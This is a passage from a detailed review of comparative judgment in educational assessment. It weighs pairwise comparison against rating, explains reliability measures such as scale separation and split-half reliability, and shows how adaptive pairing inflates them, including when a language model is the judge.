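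b_u · σ² < σ_c²

and scoring has the lower error when

b_ℓ · σ² > σ_c²

The multipliers b_u and b_ℓ depend on the noise in the choices and on how widely the items range in quality. The theory does not determine a winner when neither condition holds, which leaves a large region undecided. With the constants in the 2014 paper, b_u is at least 80, so the theory guarantees that comparison wins only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as choices. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the actual boundary requires tighter constants.

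### The experiments with online workers

Shah and colleagues also measured the noise. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them 20 cents each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the questions in pairs and choose the one with the larger answer. They then turned each worker's numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error.

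| Task | Error, choosing | Error, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
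| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another.

Both numbers in each converted choice came from the same worker, so any constant severity cancelled out. The experiment therefore tests the claim about perception separately from severity, and six of the seven tasks favour it. The margin is large only for circles and piano notes, which resemble the stimuli in the identification experiments. For taglines, the only task in which workers judged the quality of writing, choosing produced slightly more disagreement than scoring. Random choices would have produced 50 per cent disagreement, so neither group agreed on much. The workers weren't experts and a tagline is not an essay, but this task is the closest of the seven to marking, and it shows no benefit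 from comparison. A closer test is to convert examiners' own marks into pseudo-comparisons and compare them with real ones.

The figures in the table come from the 2015 paper, which revises several from 2014. The error for scored distances was 46 per cent in the 2014 paper and 20 per cent in the 2015 paper. The 2014 paper also put choosing slightly ahead of scoring on taglines.

For three tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time and compared the resulting order with the truth. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. Choices did better than scores on piano notes (0.51 against 0.30), spelling (0.28 against 0.13) and distances (0.55 against 0.09). On spelling, though, the two methods were level in the size of their errors.

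The distance result looks doubtful. If individual workers put 80 per cent of pairs in the right order, five of them together should not produce an order almost unrelated to the truth. A few extreme guesses could have distorted the averages, but the 0.09 figure also appears in the 2014 paper, alongside the 46 per cent error that the later paper replaced.

They advise collecting a small sample of both comparisons and ratings, on questions with known answers, to see which is less noisy. That is sensible for distances and piano notes, but essays have no known answers, so a researcher would have to rely on agreement between judges or on some outside measure of the pupils' ability.

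### Whether comparing saves time

For the online workers, choosing between items took 44 to 73 per cent as long as scoring them. These times are for whole tasks, so they don't show how long one comparison takes relative to one score.

Kelly and colleagues collect figures from schools on how long comparing and marking take. In one of Pollitt's studies, the faster half of the judges averaged 3 minutes 15 seconds to compare two pieces of primary-school writing. Pollitt estimated that marking one piece analytically would take 15 to 20 minutes. In a study by McMahon and Jones of pupils' reports on a chemistry experiment, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51.

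A single comparison was quicker than marking a script in both studies, but one comparison per script is not enough. At the common guideline of ten comparisons per script, the chemistry reports would need 330 seconds each, enough time to mark every report six times. The primary-school writing would need more than half an hour per piece. AQA says comparative judgment is not yet a practical replacement for examination marking because of the time and resources it requires.

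Those extra judgments probably improve reliability, but repeated marking would too. A fair trial would test ten comparisons per chemistry report against six marks, not one. Jones and Davies list efficiency among the method's attractions, but they are contrasting it with clinical interviews and with developing a new test, which can take years, whereas comparative judgment can produce a scale in a few days.

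### The critique by Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs

Kelly and colleagues reviewed how the literature on comparative judgment justifies the method. They found researchers claiming "plenty of evidence from psychology" that people compare better than they judge absolutely, but rarely citing anyone except Thurstone and Laming. Neither is enough to support that claim. Thurstone worked with things that people can judge almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting. The works by Laming that these researchers cite most often do not mention Thurstone, and nobody had explained how the two men's ideas fit together.

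Pollitt considered the assumptions of Case V plausible, and he had already argued that the method works so well in conditions Thurstone never assumed that it does not need Thurstone's psychology. Kelly and colleagues reply that nobody can consistently justify a method by its psychological basis and also call that basis irrelevant. Pollitt's defence could still succeed if advocates dropped the appeal to psychology, but they would then have to show that comparison gives better results than marking on the same scripts at the same cost.

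The other rationale Kelly and colleagues examine, which they call the "intrinsic validity" argument, is that comparative judgment is valid by its nature because it pools experts' views. They object that its supporters seldom say who counts as an expert. Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could try judging, and that those whose choices did not fit could be left out, which makes an expert someone who agrees with the panel. Supporters also welcome the variety of experts' views, which is hard to reconcile with removing the judges who differ most.

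In the chemistry study, pupils and teachers both judged the reports. Pupils gave priority to factual recall and teachers to scientific explanation, yet the reliability estimates were almost the same, 0.893 for the pupils and 0.874 for the teachers. Most people would readily trust the teachers here, but for reasons other than these estimates. The choice may be much harder when two groups of qualified judges value different things.

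Defenders of comparative judgment answer that a rubric can distort what it is meant to measure. Bisson and colleagues, who used comparative judgment to assess understanding in mathematics, accept that the method can seem opaque but call its reliance on collective expertise a strength, since a concept means whatever the relevant experts use it to mean. Jones and Davies add that judges can write comments on their choices and that researchers can check the scores against other measures of the quality being judged. To handle disputed results, Pollitt proposed recording every comparison and sending the pupil's script out for more comparisons. Kelly and colleagues accept that this would work as an appeals procedure but point out that more comparisons do not show that the judges used appropriate criteria.

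## Reliability figures from comparative judgment in practice

People who call comparative judgment highly reliable usually cite scale separation reliability (SSR). Some instead cite split-half reliability, which correlates the results of two groups of judges. The two statistics can differ a lot for the same set of judgments, and a high value of either does not show that comparing is more reliable than marking.

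### Scale separation reliability

A program that fits the Bradley–Terry model gives each script a position and a standard error, which indicates how far off that position is likely to be. The estimated positions vary partly because the scripts differ in quality and partly because the estimates contain error. SSR is the share of the variance that remains after subtracting the error:

SSR = (variance of the estimates − mean squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

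If the estimates have a variance of 2.25 and the mean squared standard error is 0.36, SSR is (2.25 − 0.36) / 2.25, or 0.84. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7 and call values above 0.8 high.

Even with a high SSR, the position of a single script can be uncertain. In this example the standard deviation of the positions is 1.5 logits and a typical standard error is 0.6. The 95 per cent margin of error is therefore about 1.2 logits either way, so a script placed at 1.0 could belong anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2. If the positions are normally distributed around zero, that range runs from just below the middle of the group to the top tenth.

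SSR also depends on how much the scripts differ. If the judges placed a more uniform set of scripts with the same precision and the variance of the estimates were only 0.90, SSR would fall to 0.60.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* recounts that researchers took scale separation reliability (SSR) directly from work on the Rasch model. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody had checked whether SSR means the same thing in comparative judgment. The model used in comparative judgment has the same form as the Rasch model, but it does not include the judges, who decide the outcomes. Some researchers read SSR as a measure of how consistent the judgments are with one another, while others use it to predict whether a second panel would agree with the first.

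### Split-half reliability

Split-half reliability directly addresses the question about a second panel. Researchers randomly assign the judges to two groups, fit the model to each group's judgments separately, and correlate the two sets of positions. Test designers can split a test's questions instead and correlate people's scores on the two halves, but splitting the scripts would leave too few of the compared pairs intact. Because a single split of the judges could give an unusually high or low correlation, researchers typically repeat the process 100 or 1,000 times and report the mean or median.

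The result is easy to interpret but tends to be too low, because each half contains only half the judgments. A standard adjustment, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation r between the halves:

2r / (1 + r)

The formula raises a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82. It was designed for tests made up of questions, so applying it to judges is an approximation. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) still found that adjusted split-half figures were closer to SSR than unadjusted ones.

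### How many comparisons a script needs

Researchers count comparisons per script in two ways. Some divide the total number of comparisons by the number of scripts, as in the common guideline of ten per script. Others count how many times each script appears, which gives a figure twice as large because each comparison involves two scripts. The figures below refer to appearances.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) examined 49 assessments, each with 6 to 1,089 scripts and 4 to 127 judges. An SSR of 0.70 took 10 to 14 appearances per script, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. For 100 scripts, that means 500 to 700 judgments for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. SSR was related to the number of appearances per script, but not to the number of scripts or judges on their own. Panels of experts or of students judging their peers were more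 likely than panels of novices to reach the point where extra judgments add very little.

The earlier study by Verhavert and colleagues includes several cases in which different groups judged the same work:

| Work | Judges | Appearances per script | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 job applicants' CVs | 7 human resources consultants | 22 | 0.88 |
| The same CVs | 51 psychology students | 15 | 0.62 |
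| The same CVs | 50 other psychology students | 15 | 0.66 |
| 22 reflections on medical internships | 9 professors of medicine | 19 | 0.77 |
| The same reflections | 35 laypeople | 30 | 0.67 |
| 20 mood boards | 5 professors of interior architecture | 20 | 0.75 |
| The same mood boards | 16 students of interior architecture | 18 | 0.80 |
| The same mood boards | 19 other students | 22 | 0.76 |

The consultants may have had a higher SSR than the students partly because they made more comparisons. That can't explain the difference between the professors of medicine and the laypeople, because the laypeople made more comparisons and still had a lower SSR. The students of interior architecture had an SSR at least as high as their professors', but the two groups may have preferred different mood boards.

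Kinnear and colleagues asked for the original judgments behind 102 papers rather than rely on published figures, some of which may come from an incorrect formula. They obtained the judgments for 33 of the papers. With data from eight more reports, they had 101 datasets, most of them from education. In the others, people compared things such as cold-brew coffees, images of solar eruptions and posts in the Brazilian cabinet.

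They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are scripts, which gives each script about twenty appearances because each comparison involves two scripts. Exercises of that size tended to produce an SSR of at least 0.8. The two meta-analyses agree fairly well, since twenty lies between the 2019 figures for 0.70 and 0.90, but differences in counting can obscure this. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, from the software provider RM Compare, sets "10 comparisons per item" against the older 26 to 37 and describes the change as substantial, but the 10 is total comparisons divided by total items, while the 26 to 37 are appearances per item.

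Twenty appearances per script do not guarantee a reliable scale. Among the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues used for this analysis, the number of appearances explained only 28 per cent of the variation in SSR. Their fitted equation gives an average SSR of about 0.85 and an average split-half reliability of about 0.66 at twenty appearances. Doubling the number of judgments adds only about 0.02 to the SSR and less than 0.05 to the split-half reliability. Much of the remaining variation could come from differences in the judges and in what they judge.

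### How well SSR predicts agreement between panels

Verhavert and colleagues (2017) tested SSR against split-half reliability in 27 datasets whose SSRs ranged from 0.62 to 0.93 and averaged 0.80. They divided each panel of judges in half in every possible way, or in 1,000 ways if the panel was large. A panel of ten judges, for example, can form two groups of five in 126 ways. They compared the correlation between the halves with the SSR of the whole panel and with the SSR of each half.

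The comparison with a single half is fairer, because the SSR and the correlation then come from similar amounts of data. In that comparison, SSR was about right on average, but in a single exercise it could be off by as much as 0.25 or 0.3 in either direction. Verhavert and colleagues counted differences of up to 0.3 as small and concluded that SSR can be used to measure agreement between judges. This seems generous, since an error of 0.3 could make 0.60 look like 0.90. Their results support using SSR to describe many exercises together more than trusting it for any one of them.

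They also acknowledged that their halves were not fully independent, because the software chose new pairs partly on the basis of earlier ones. Five of the assessments allowed a better check, because entirely separate groups had judged the same work. SSR was again fairly close to the correlation between groups, with gaps of up to about 0.3, although the groups sometimes differed in size and expertise.

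Kinnear and colleagues repeated the test with more data. They used only the 64 datasets that they knew to be non-adaptive, because adaptive pairing inflates SSR. Across these datasets, SSR and split-half reliability had a correlation of 0.86, but their values often differed widely. On the best-fit line, an SSR of 0.70 corresponds to a split-half reliability of 0.38, an SSR of 0.80 to 0.58, and an SSR of 0.90 to 0.77.

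Part of this gap arises because SSR uses all the judgments, while the split-half correlation compares scores that each come from only half of them. Kinnear and colleagues removed this difference by dividing each panel at random, calculating SSR from one half, and comparing it with the correlation between the two halves. They did this 100 times for each dataset and took the medians. Of the 35 datasets with a half-panel SSR above 0.8, 32 had a correlation above 0.7, as did 25 of the 26 with an SSR above 0.85.

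They concluded that SSR can stand in for the agreement between two panels if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of programming hints from people and AI systems, reported reliabilities of 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60 for its four tasks. Three of these meet the usual threshold, but none reaches 0.8.

Thirty-five datasets is a small sample, and three of them had an SSR above 0.8 but fell short on agreement. Kinnear and colleagues therefore advise also reporting split-half reliability, and collecting twice as many comparisons, when judges might find the work unusually difficult to judge. A split-half figure applies only to judges like those on the panel, because both halves come from the same group.

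### When judges hold different views of quality

SSR can be too high if the judges value different things. The standard errors in its formula account for the limited number of judgments, but not for the possibility that other judges would have different tastes.

In the earlier example, 1.89 of the total variance of 2.25 counts as real differences between scripts. Suppose 0.30 of that 1.89 comes from the personal tastes of a panel of five judges. SSR is still 0.84, but a new panel of five would share only the other 1.59, so the correlation between the two panels would be 1.59 / 2.25, or 0.71.

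If fifty judges make the same total number of comparisons, their tastes largely average out and contribute only about 0.03. SSR falls slightly, to 0.82, but the results are more repeatable, as the correlation with another panel of fifty rises to 0.80.

An unpublished study in Kinnear and colleagues' data may be a real case of this. Its nine novice judges produced an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of 0.26, the lowest in the collection. The Spearman–Brown adjustment raises that to 0.41. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few judgments, and that split-half reliability is especially sensitive to differences of opinion between judges.

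However, disagreement doesn't always inflate SSR. When members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each sample appeared more than 100 times. Tastes in food differ, but each person made only three to five comparisons, too few for anyone's preferences to affect the scale much. The disagreements brought the results closer to fifty-fifty and reduced the differences between samples. Overstatement should be most likely when a few judges with different tastes each make many comparisons.

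If a single language model makes all the comparisons, SSR includes all of its preferences as real differences between scripts, and researchers cannot calculate a split-half figure with only one judge.

Simulations allow a direct check on SSR, because the researcher sets the true position of every script. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma ran such simulations for *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022). They report from earlier simulations that SSR may overstate reliability when judges view the same scripts differently. In the 2022 study, they gave all the simulated judges one shared scale to see how SSR behaves without that problem. They simulated sets of 20 to 100 scripts and varied how much the scripts differed in quality. After each new comparison, they recalculated SSR and compared it with the true reliability, defined as the squared correlation between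 the true and estimated positions.

In almost all conditions, SSR was close to the true value on average once each script had appeared about 30 times. With fewer comparisons, it could still be too high in individual runs. When the simulated scripts were all equally good, the correct SSR was zero, but with 30 scripts, SSR was too high on average until each script had appeared about 25 times.

Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 appearances per script. They chose this number for the least favourable condition they considered, which had only 20 scripts of fairly similar quality, and they allowed SSR to fall as much as 0.10 below the true reliability. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take 72 appearances. Kinnear and colleagues recommend about half as many as Crompvoets and colleagues. Twenty appearances may be enough to produce a reliable scale, but it may take 41 to be confident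 that the SSR calculated from it is accurate.

### Why SSR is not comparable with the correlation between two markers

Suppose two people mark the same essays and their marks have a correlation of 0.60, while a comparative judgment exercise on those essays has an SSR of 0.84. The higher figure doesn't show that comparing is more reliable, because the SSR describes a scale for which judges may have read each essay twenty times, while the correlation describes marks that each come from a single reading.

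A general version of the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this matters. If one mark has reliability r, the average of k independent marks has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When r is 0.60, the average of four marks has a reliability of 0.86, slightly above the SSR of 0.84. If each appearance of an essay adds equally to the result, the formula applied in reverse to an SSR of 0.84 from twenty appearances gives a reliability of only about 0.21 for one appearance. The scale is reliable mainly because it combines so many judgments.

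The amount of work matters as well as the number of readings. In the chemistry study, ten comparisons per report took about as long as marking each report six times. If single marks had a reliability of 0.60, the average of six marks would have a reliability of 0.90.

The correlation between two markers also reflects any difference in what they value, while SSR comes from one panel and can miss such differences. SSR therefore has two advantages over the correlation that are unrelated to whether people judge better when they compare.

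Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, tested the two methods more fairly by randomly assigning judges to assess the same 35 texts either with rubrics or by comparing them in pairs. They found that both methods took a similar amount of time to reach a stable order.

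## Simulations of adaptive comparative judgment and its inflated reliability

Some of the highest reliability figures for comparative judgment, between 0.95 and 0.97, come from exercises with adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to decide which two scripts a judge sees next. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Pollitt's 2012 claim that comparison is more reliable than rubrics rests on a study that used adaptive pairing and measured its success by scale separation reliability (SSR). Later work showed that this combination can produce a high SSR when judgments are poor or even random.

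### Why software chooses the pairs

A set of 150 scripts contains 11,175 possible pairs. If each script appears in ten comparisons, judges see at most 750 of those pairs, so the choice of pairs matters. Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information because the result is predictable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first script wins. This is 0.25 when the scripts are equally good but only 0.09 when one has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so it takes nearly three of these uneven comparisons to learn as much as from one between equal scripts.

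Pollitt took the idea from computer adaptive testing, in which a program re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer and picks the next question to match. Such tests had needed at most half as many questions as ordinary ones, and he expected a similar reduction in the number of comparisons. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, notes that the benefit of adaptive testing is most often used to justify shorter tests.

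The analogy is imperfect because designers of an adaptive test try out the questions on other people first, so they know how hard each question is before the candidate starts. Comparative judgment needs no such trials, which Whitehouse and Pollitt counted as an advantage. But without them, the program has to estimate how good a script's opponents are from the same few judgments it uses to place the script.

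### Pollitt's algorithm

Pollitt's algorithm had its first full trial in e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that assessed digital portfolios in design and technology. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, explains that judging went in rounds, each ending when every portfolio had appeared in at least one new comparison.

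In the first round, the software paired portfolios at random and gave each winner a point. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios that had the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds, each portfolio had between zero and four points, which put them in a rough order.

From the fifth round, the software fitted the model and gave every portfolio a provisional position. It then searched for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the stronger portfolio's odds of winning are roughly 2 to 1. Such a pair provides about 90 per cent as much information as an exactly equal pair, which judges would have struggled to separate. The software also evened out how often each portfolio appeared and avoided showing a judge the same pair twice. After each round it re-estimated all the positions and chose new pairs. Judging stopped when the results met preset conditions, which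 in e-scape took 17 rounds.

### The trials that made its name

The e-scape team first tested the method on paper. Six researchers compared 20 portfolios whose order the team already knew from an earlier project, and the new order had a correlation of 0.89 with the old one. The researchers often had to wait for portfolios that someone else was reading, which convinced the team that the method needed to run online.

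The main trial used 357 portfolios from 17 schools, each containing about seven hours of a pupil's design work. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers at those schools, made 3,416 comparisons, about 5 per cent of the possible pairs. The portfolios' positions had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical error of 0.67, which gave a reliability of 0.95. Pollitt also reported a reliability of 0.96 for 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged nine to eleven, from 8,161 comparisons by 54 judges.

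Whitehouse and Pollitt used three opening rounds instead of four in their trial with 564 geography essays. Reliability passed 0.9 by the end of the seventh round and finished at 0.97. They called this very high compared with the correlation of 0.59 between two markers on a similar question. However, the 0.97 was based on more than twelve readings of each essay.

In the same trial, the scale's correlation with the essays' original marks was only 0.63, which is a reason for caution. Unreliable marking could partly explain the low correlation. If single marks had a reliability of 0.59 and the scale really had a reliability of 0.97, their correlation would be about 0.76 if they measured exactly the same thing, which is still higher than 0.63.

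The scale's standard deviation of 4.96 logits is harder to explain. It means that an essay one standard deviation above another should beat it more than 99 times in 100. All the essays answered the same question about managing river floods, and markers often disagreed about essays of this kind. It seems unlikely that judges could separate them so decisively.

The trial also shows why boards wanted to save judging time. About 23,000 candidates had taken the paper, and Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges, at a median of 133 seconds per comparison, would each need nearly 15 hours to judge one essay from every candidate. That allows only about one comparison per essay. The trial used six, and at that rate each judge would need about 88 hours.

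### Bramley's simulations

Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, tried the method on simulated judgments in 2015. The clearest test is to make the judgments random. No script is then better than any other, so the fitted order is meaningless and the true reliability is zero.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing produced SSRs above 0.8 from such data, high enough to pass the stricter threshold that Kinnear and colleagues later recommended for non-adaptive exercises. The simulations also showed that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate SSR more generally. According to RM Compare's summary, the inflation arose when software paired scripts aggressively and each script appeared in very few comparisons.

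Bramley's co-author, Chris Wheadon, worked at No More Marking, a company whose software many schools and researchers use for comparative judgment. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that concern about inflated reliability led the company to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. It now normally asks schools for twenty appearances per script.

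### How early luck becomes lasting separation

Suppose judges compare 100 equally good scripts by tossing a coin. The first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers, separated only by luck. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the first round remains the only evidence about how the two groups compare, and the winners won all 50 of those comparisons. Even after nine more rounds, the model will put the groups as far apart as the program allows.

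With random pairing, about half the comparisons in each later round would be between an early winner and an early loser, and the losers would win half of those. After nine such rounds, the early winners would have won about 59 per cent of all comparisons between the two groups, down from 100 per cent, which is a gap of less than 0.4 logits. More rounds would shrink the gap further.

The same thing happens in Pollitt's opening rounds, but to a lesser degree, because a script that loses and then wins has as many points as one that wins and then loses, so the two can meet. Hamilton and Tawn describe it at the top of the scale, where two strong scripts of similar quality meet. One has to win, and the model then places it very high because it beat a strong opponent. If the two met often enough, their shares of the wins would show how close they are, but in a real exercise they may meet only once.

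Hamilton and Tawn show that the model gives the same estimates from the same set of results, however the software chose the pairs, but that adaptive selection changes how often misleading sets of results turn up. They compare this with estimating a probability from trials that stop at the first success. If many people each toss a fair coin ten times and report the share of heads, their reports average 0.5. If each person instead stops at the first head, the reports will be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and will average about 0.69. Each report is accurate for its own tosses, but the stopping rule raises the average.

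SSR does not reveal the problem because its formula counts the extra spread as real differences between scripts. With a typical error of 0.8 logits, SSR is 0.72 when the standard deviation is 1.5 and 0.97 when it is 4.65.

### The same 150 essays, paired two ways

Pollitt replied later in 2015 that Bramley's simulations did not represent real exercises. In his own simulations, he took a realistic spread of scripts from the results of earlier adaptive trials. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello called this circular, because they suspected that the spreads in those trials were inflated. More simulation could not settle this, so they collected real judgments.

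They used 150 essays from a GCSE English examination. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, which reuses the essays, describes them as diary entries or blogs of around 500 words about changing one's mind. The judges were all examiners for the same board, and they worked in three exercises:

| Exercise | Essays | Judges | Appearances per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 150 | 18 | 14.4 |
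| Every essay against every other | 20 of the 150 | 17 of the same judges | 17 |
| Random pairs | 150 | 16 others | 13.3 |

The adaptive exercise had an SSR of 0.97 and the random one 0.72. Bramley and Vitello measured how far the adaptive scale had stretched by using the 20 essays in the middle exercise, where judges compared almost every possible pair and the software did not choose the pairs. They then corrected the adaptive reliability from 0.97 to 0.84. An earlier conference version, *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017), gave 0.82 for the corrected figure and 0.70 for random pairs.

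The standard deviation of the essay scores was 4.65 logits on the adaptive scale, 1.77 on the random one, and 1.52 when Hamilton and Tawn combined all the judgments without any correction. On the adaptive scale, the odds that a judge prefers an essay to one a standard deviation below it are about 100 to 1. On the combined scale they are less than 5 to 1, which is much more plausible. The typical error, calculated from the SSRs, was about 0.8 logits in the adaptive exercise and 0.9 in the random one, so nearly all the difference in SSR came from the difference in spread. SSR was also higher for the adaptive judgments alone than for all the judgments together, although more evidence ought to make a scale more reliable.

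The corrected figure of 0.84 is still above 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have produced a real gain. But the two exercises had different judges, and the adaptive one had slightly more comparisons. Vitello and Bramley also compared both scales with marks that the Principal Examiner, who leads the marking of a paper, had given the candidates for the same essay and for a different one. The random scale correlated slightly more strongly with these marks. The difference was too small to show that random pairing is better, but it is no evidence that the adaptive scale was more accurate, despite its much higher SSR.

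### The revised algorithm

The company behind Pollitt's software, then called Digital Assess, found a similar problem when two panels ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. Kimbell reports that SSR was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics with the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSRs of about 0.9. Some of the gap for the essays could come from the panels valuing different things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive pairing.

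Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch then simulated the algorithm for the company, with 100 scripts and 40 rounds of judging, and repeated each simulation 40 times. SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under every condition they tried. Adaptive pairing made the bias worse when judges were inconsistent, but when judges could separate the scripts easily, it reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

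They recommended that the software stop choosing the closest pairs and keep scripts at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart. They also advised against trusting SSR until judges had completed 15 rounds with a 1.5-logit gap, or 12 with a 2.5-logit gap. Kimbell presented these recommendations to Bramley in 2020. Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and a standard deviation of 1.9 was realistic, and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the bias. He also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, given that random pairs are safe and only somewhat slower.

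The formula for information suggests that he was at least partly right. Scripts 1.5 logits apart provide 0.15 units of information per comparison. If scripts have a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs provide about 0.125 on average, so the revised rule gains at most about a fifth. A gap of 2.5 logits provides only 0.07, which is less than random pairing. Adaptive pairing gains much more when the standard deviation is 6.6, the value Rangel-Smith and Lynch used for expert judges. Random pairs then provide only about 0.04, and a gap of 1.5 logits provides more than three times as much. So a large gain depends on scripts being as widely spread as the early trials suggested, and Bramley and Vitello's experiment gives reason to doubt that they are.

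RM Education later acquired the algorithm, adopted the recommendations and now sells the software as RM Compare. The company accepts that the inflation was real and considers the problem dealt with. RM Compare's *Adaptivity* says that most sessions reach very high confidence in 10 to 12 rounds, which is fewer than the 15 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch required with a gap of 1.5. The software also lets users stop when SSR reaches the level they want. This adds another source of bias, because SSR fluctuates as results come in, and someone who stops when it first reaches a chosen level is more likely to stop when it is too high.

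Measures other than SSR provide better evidence for the revised software. RM Compare's *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026) describes a study in which examiners, almost all new to the method, produced results that closely tracked conventional law-school grades. RM Compare also cites work on spoken language in which its rankings agreed closely with experts' rubric-based judgments. Such agreement supports the order of the scripts, but it can't show whether the distances between them are too large.

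### Correcting the scale afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn looked for a way to keep the closest pairs and correct the estimates instead. Most programs already adjust the estimates slightly to cope with scripts that win or lose every comparison, using a penalty that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. No More Marking's software does this by treating a script with no wins as if it had a fraction of a win, and one with no losses as if it had a fraction of a loss.

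They simulated 100 scripts with a standard deviation of 2 and 20 rounds of judging, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three distributions of quality, with random and with Swiss pairing. Four penalties worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairs, all four still placed the best scripts too high and the worst too low, but one did so much less than the others. That penalty works as if every script had also won and lost a tiny fraction of a comparison against every other script. This adds evidence about pairs of scripts that are far apart in quality, which adaptive software rarely shows to judges.

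The penalty also worked on Bramley and Vitello's data. It reduced the standard deviation of the adaptive scale from 4.60 to 1.91, while No More Marking's penalty reduced it only to 3.76. A stronger version reduced it to 1.43, within the range of 1.24 to 1.45 that different penalties gave for the combined data. But Hamilton and Tawn could tell that the stronger version was right for the adaptive scale only because they had the other two exercises to compare it with. It also shrank the random scale too much. The right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing is and also on how much the scripts differ, which users do not know in advance.

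Hamilton and Tawn therefore also proposed a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulating the exercise many times and then subtracts it. It removed most of the bias in simulations. However, it requires the exact rules the software used to choose pairs, so they could not try it on Bramley and Vitello's adaptive exercise, for which those rules were not available. Anyone who plans an adaptive exercise should keep a full record of the pairing rules.

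### Adaptive pairing with a language model as judge

When the judge is a language model, developers can often avoid the problem by judging every pair. For 150 scripts, judging every pair in both orders takes 22,350 judgments, not much more than the 19,500 in one run of the tests in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. But 10,000 scripts make nearly 50 million pairs, so developers have to choose a subset, and adaptive pairing becomes attractive again.

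The coin-tossing example applies to language model judges too. A model that cannot tell two answers apart will still choose one if the prompt requires it. If many of its choices are close to random, adaptive pairing can turn them into a wide scale with a high SSR. The size of this inflation depends on how much the answers differ and how consistently the model chooses, so the figures from examiners are a poor guide to it.

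Choosing close pairs also gives position bias more influence. Suppose a model favours the first answer by 0.5 logits. Between two equally good answers, the first then wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the first answer is much better and would win 90 per cent of the time without the bias, the bias raises that only to 94 per cent. Adaptive software selects the pairs whose results this bias can most easily change, so showing each pair in both orders becomes more important.

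If the model always gives the same answer to the same comparison, its answers can put the scripts in order but can't show how far apart they are. Close comparisons can still help to sort the scripts, but the gaps on the fitted scale will come mainly from the fitting program's penalty.

Developers can test for inflation by holding back a random sample of pairs. They fit the scale to the adaptive comparisons, use it to predict the results for the held-back pairs, and have the model judge those pairs. If scripts predicted to win 95 per cent of the time win only 75 per cent, the scale puts them more than twice as far apart as it should. Bramley and Vitello ran a small test of this kind, in which examiners from the random exercise repeatedly compared three pairs chosen by their positions on the adaptive scale.

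Repeating the whole adaptive exercise with the same model is a weaker test, because both runs use the same judge and the same rule for choosing pairs. Testing on held-back pairs can't detect a bias that affects all the model's judgments, such as a bias toward long answers. That requires a measure from outside the model, such as the examiner's marks Vitello and Bramley used.

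## Experiments that set human comparison against human rating

To test whether people compare better than they rate, researchers must have people do both and check the results against a measure independent of both methods. Most of the experiments use examination scripts from England. Reliability figures from the two methods are hard to compare, so several researchers instead use predictive value, the correlation of the scores with other measures of the same pupils' achievement. If one method measures writing better, its scores should agree more closely with the pupils' results on other English tasks.

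### Ordering two scripts and grading one

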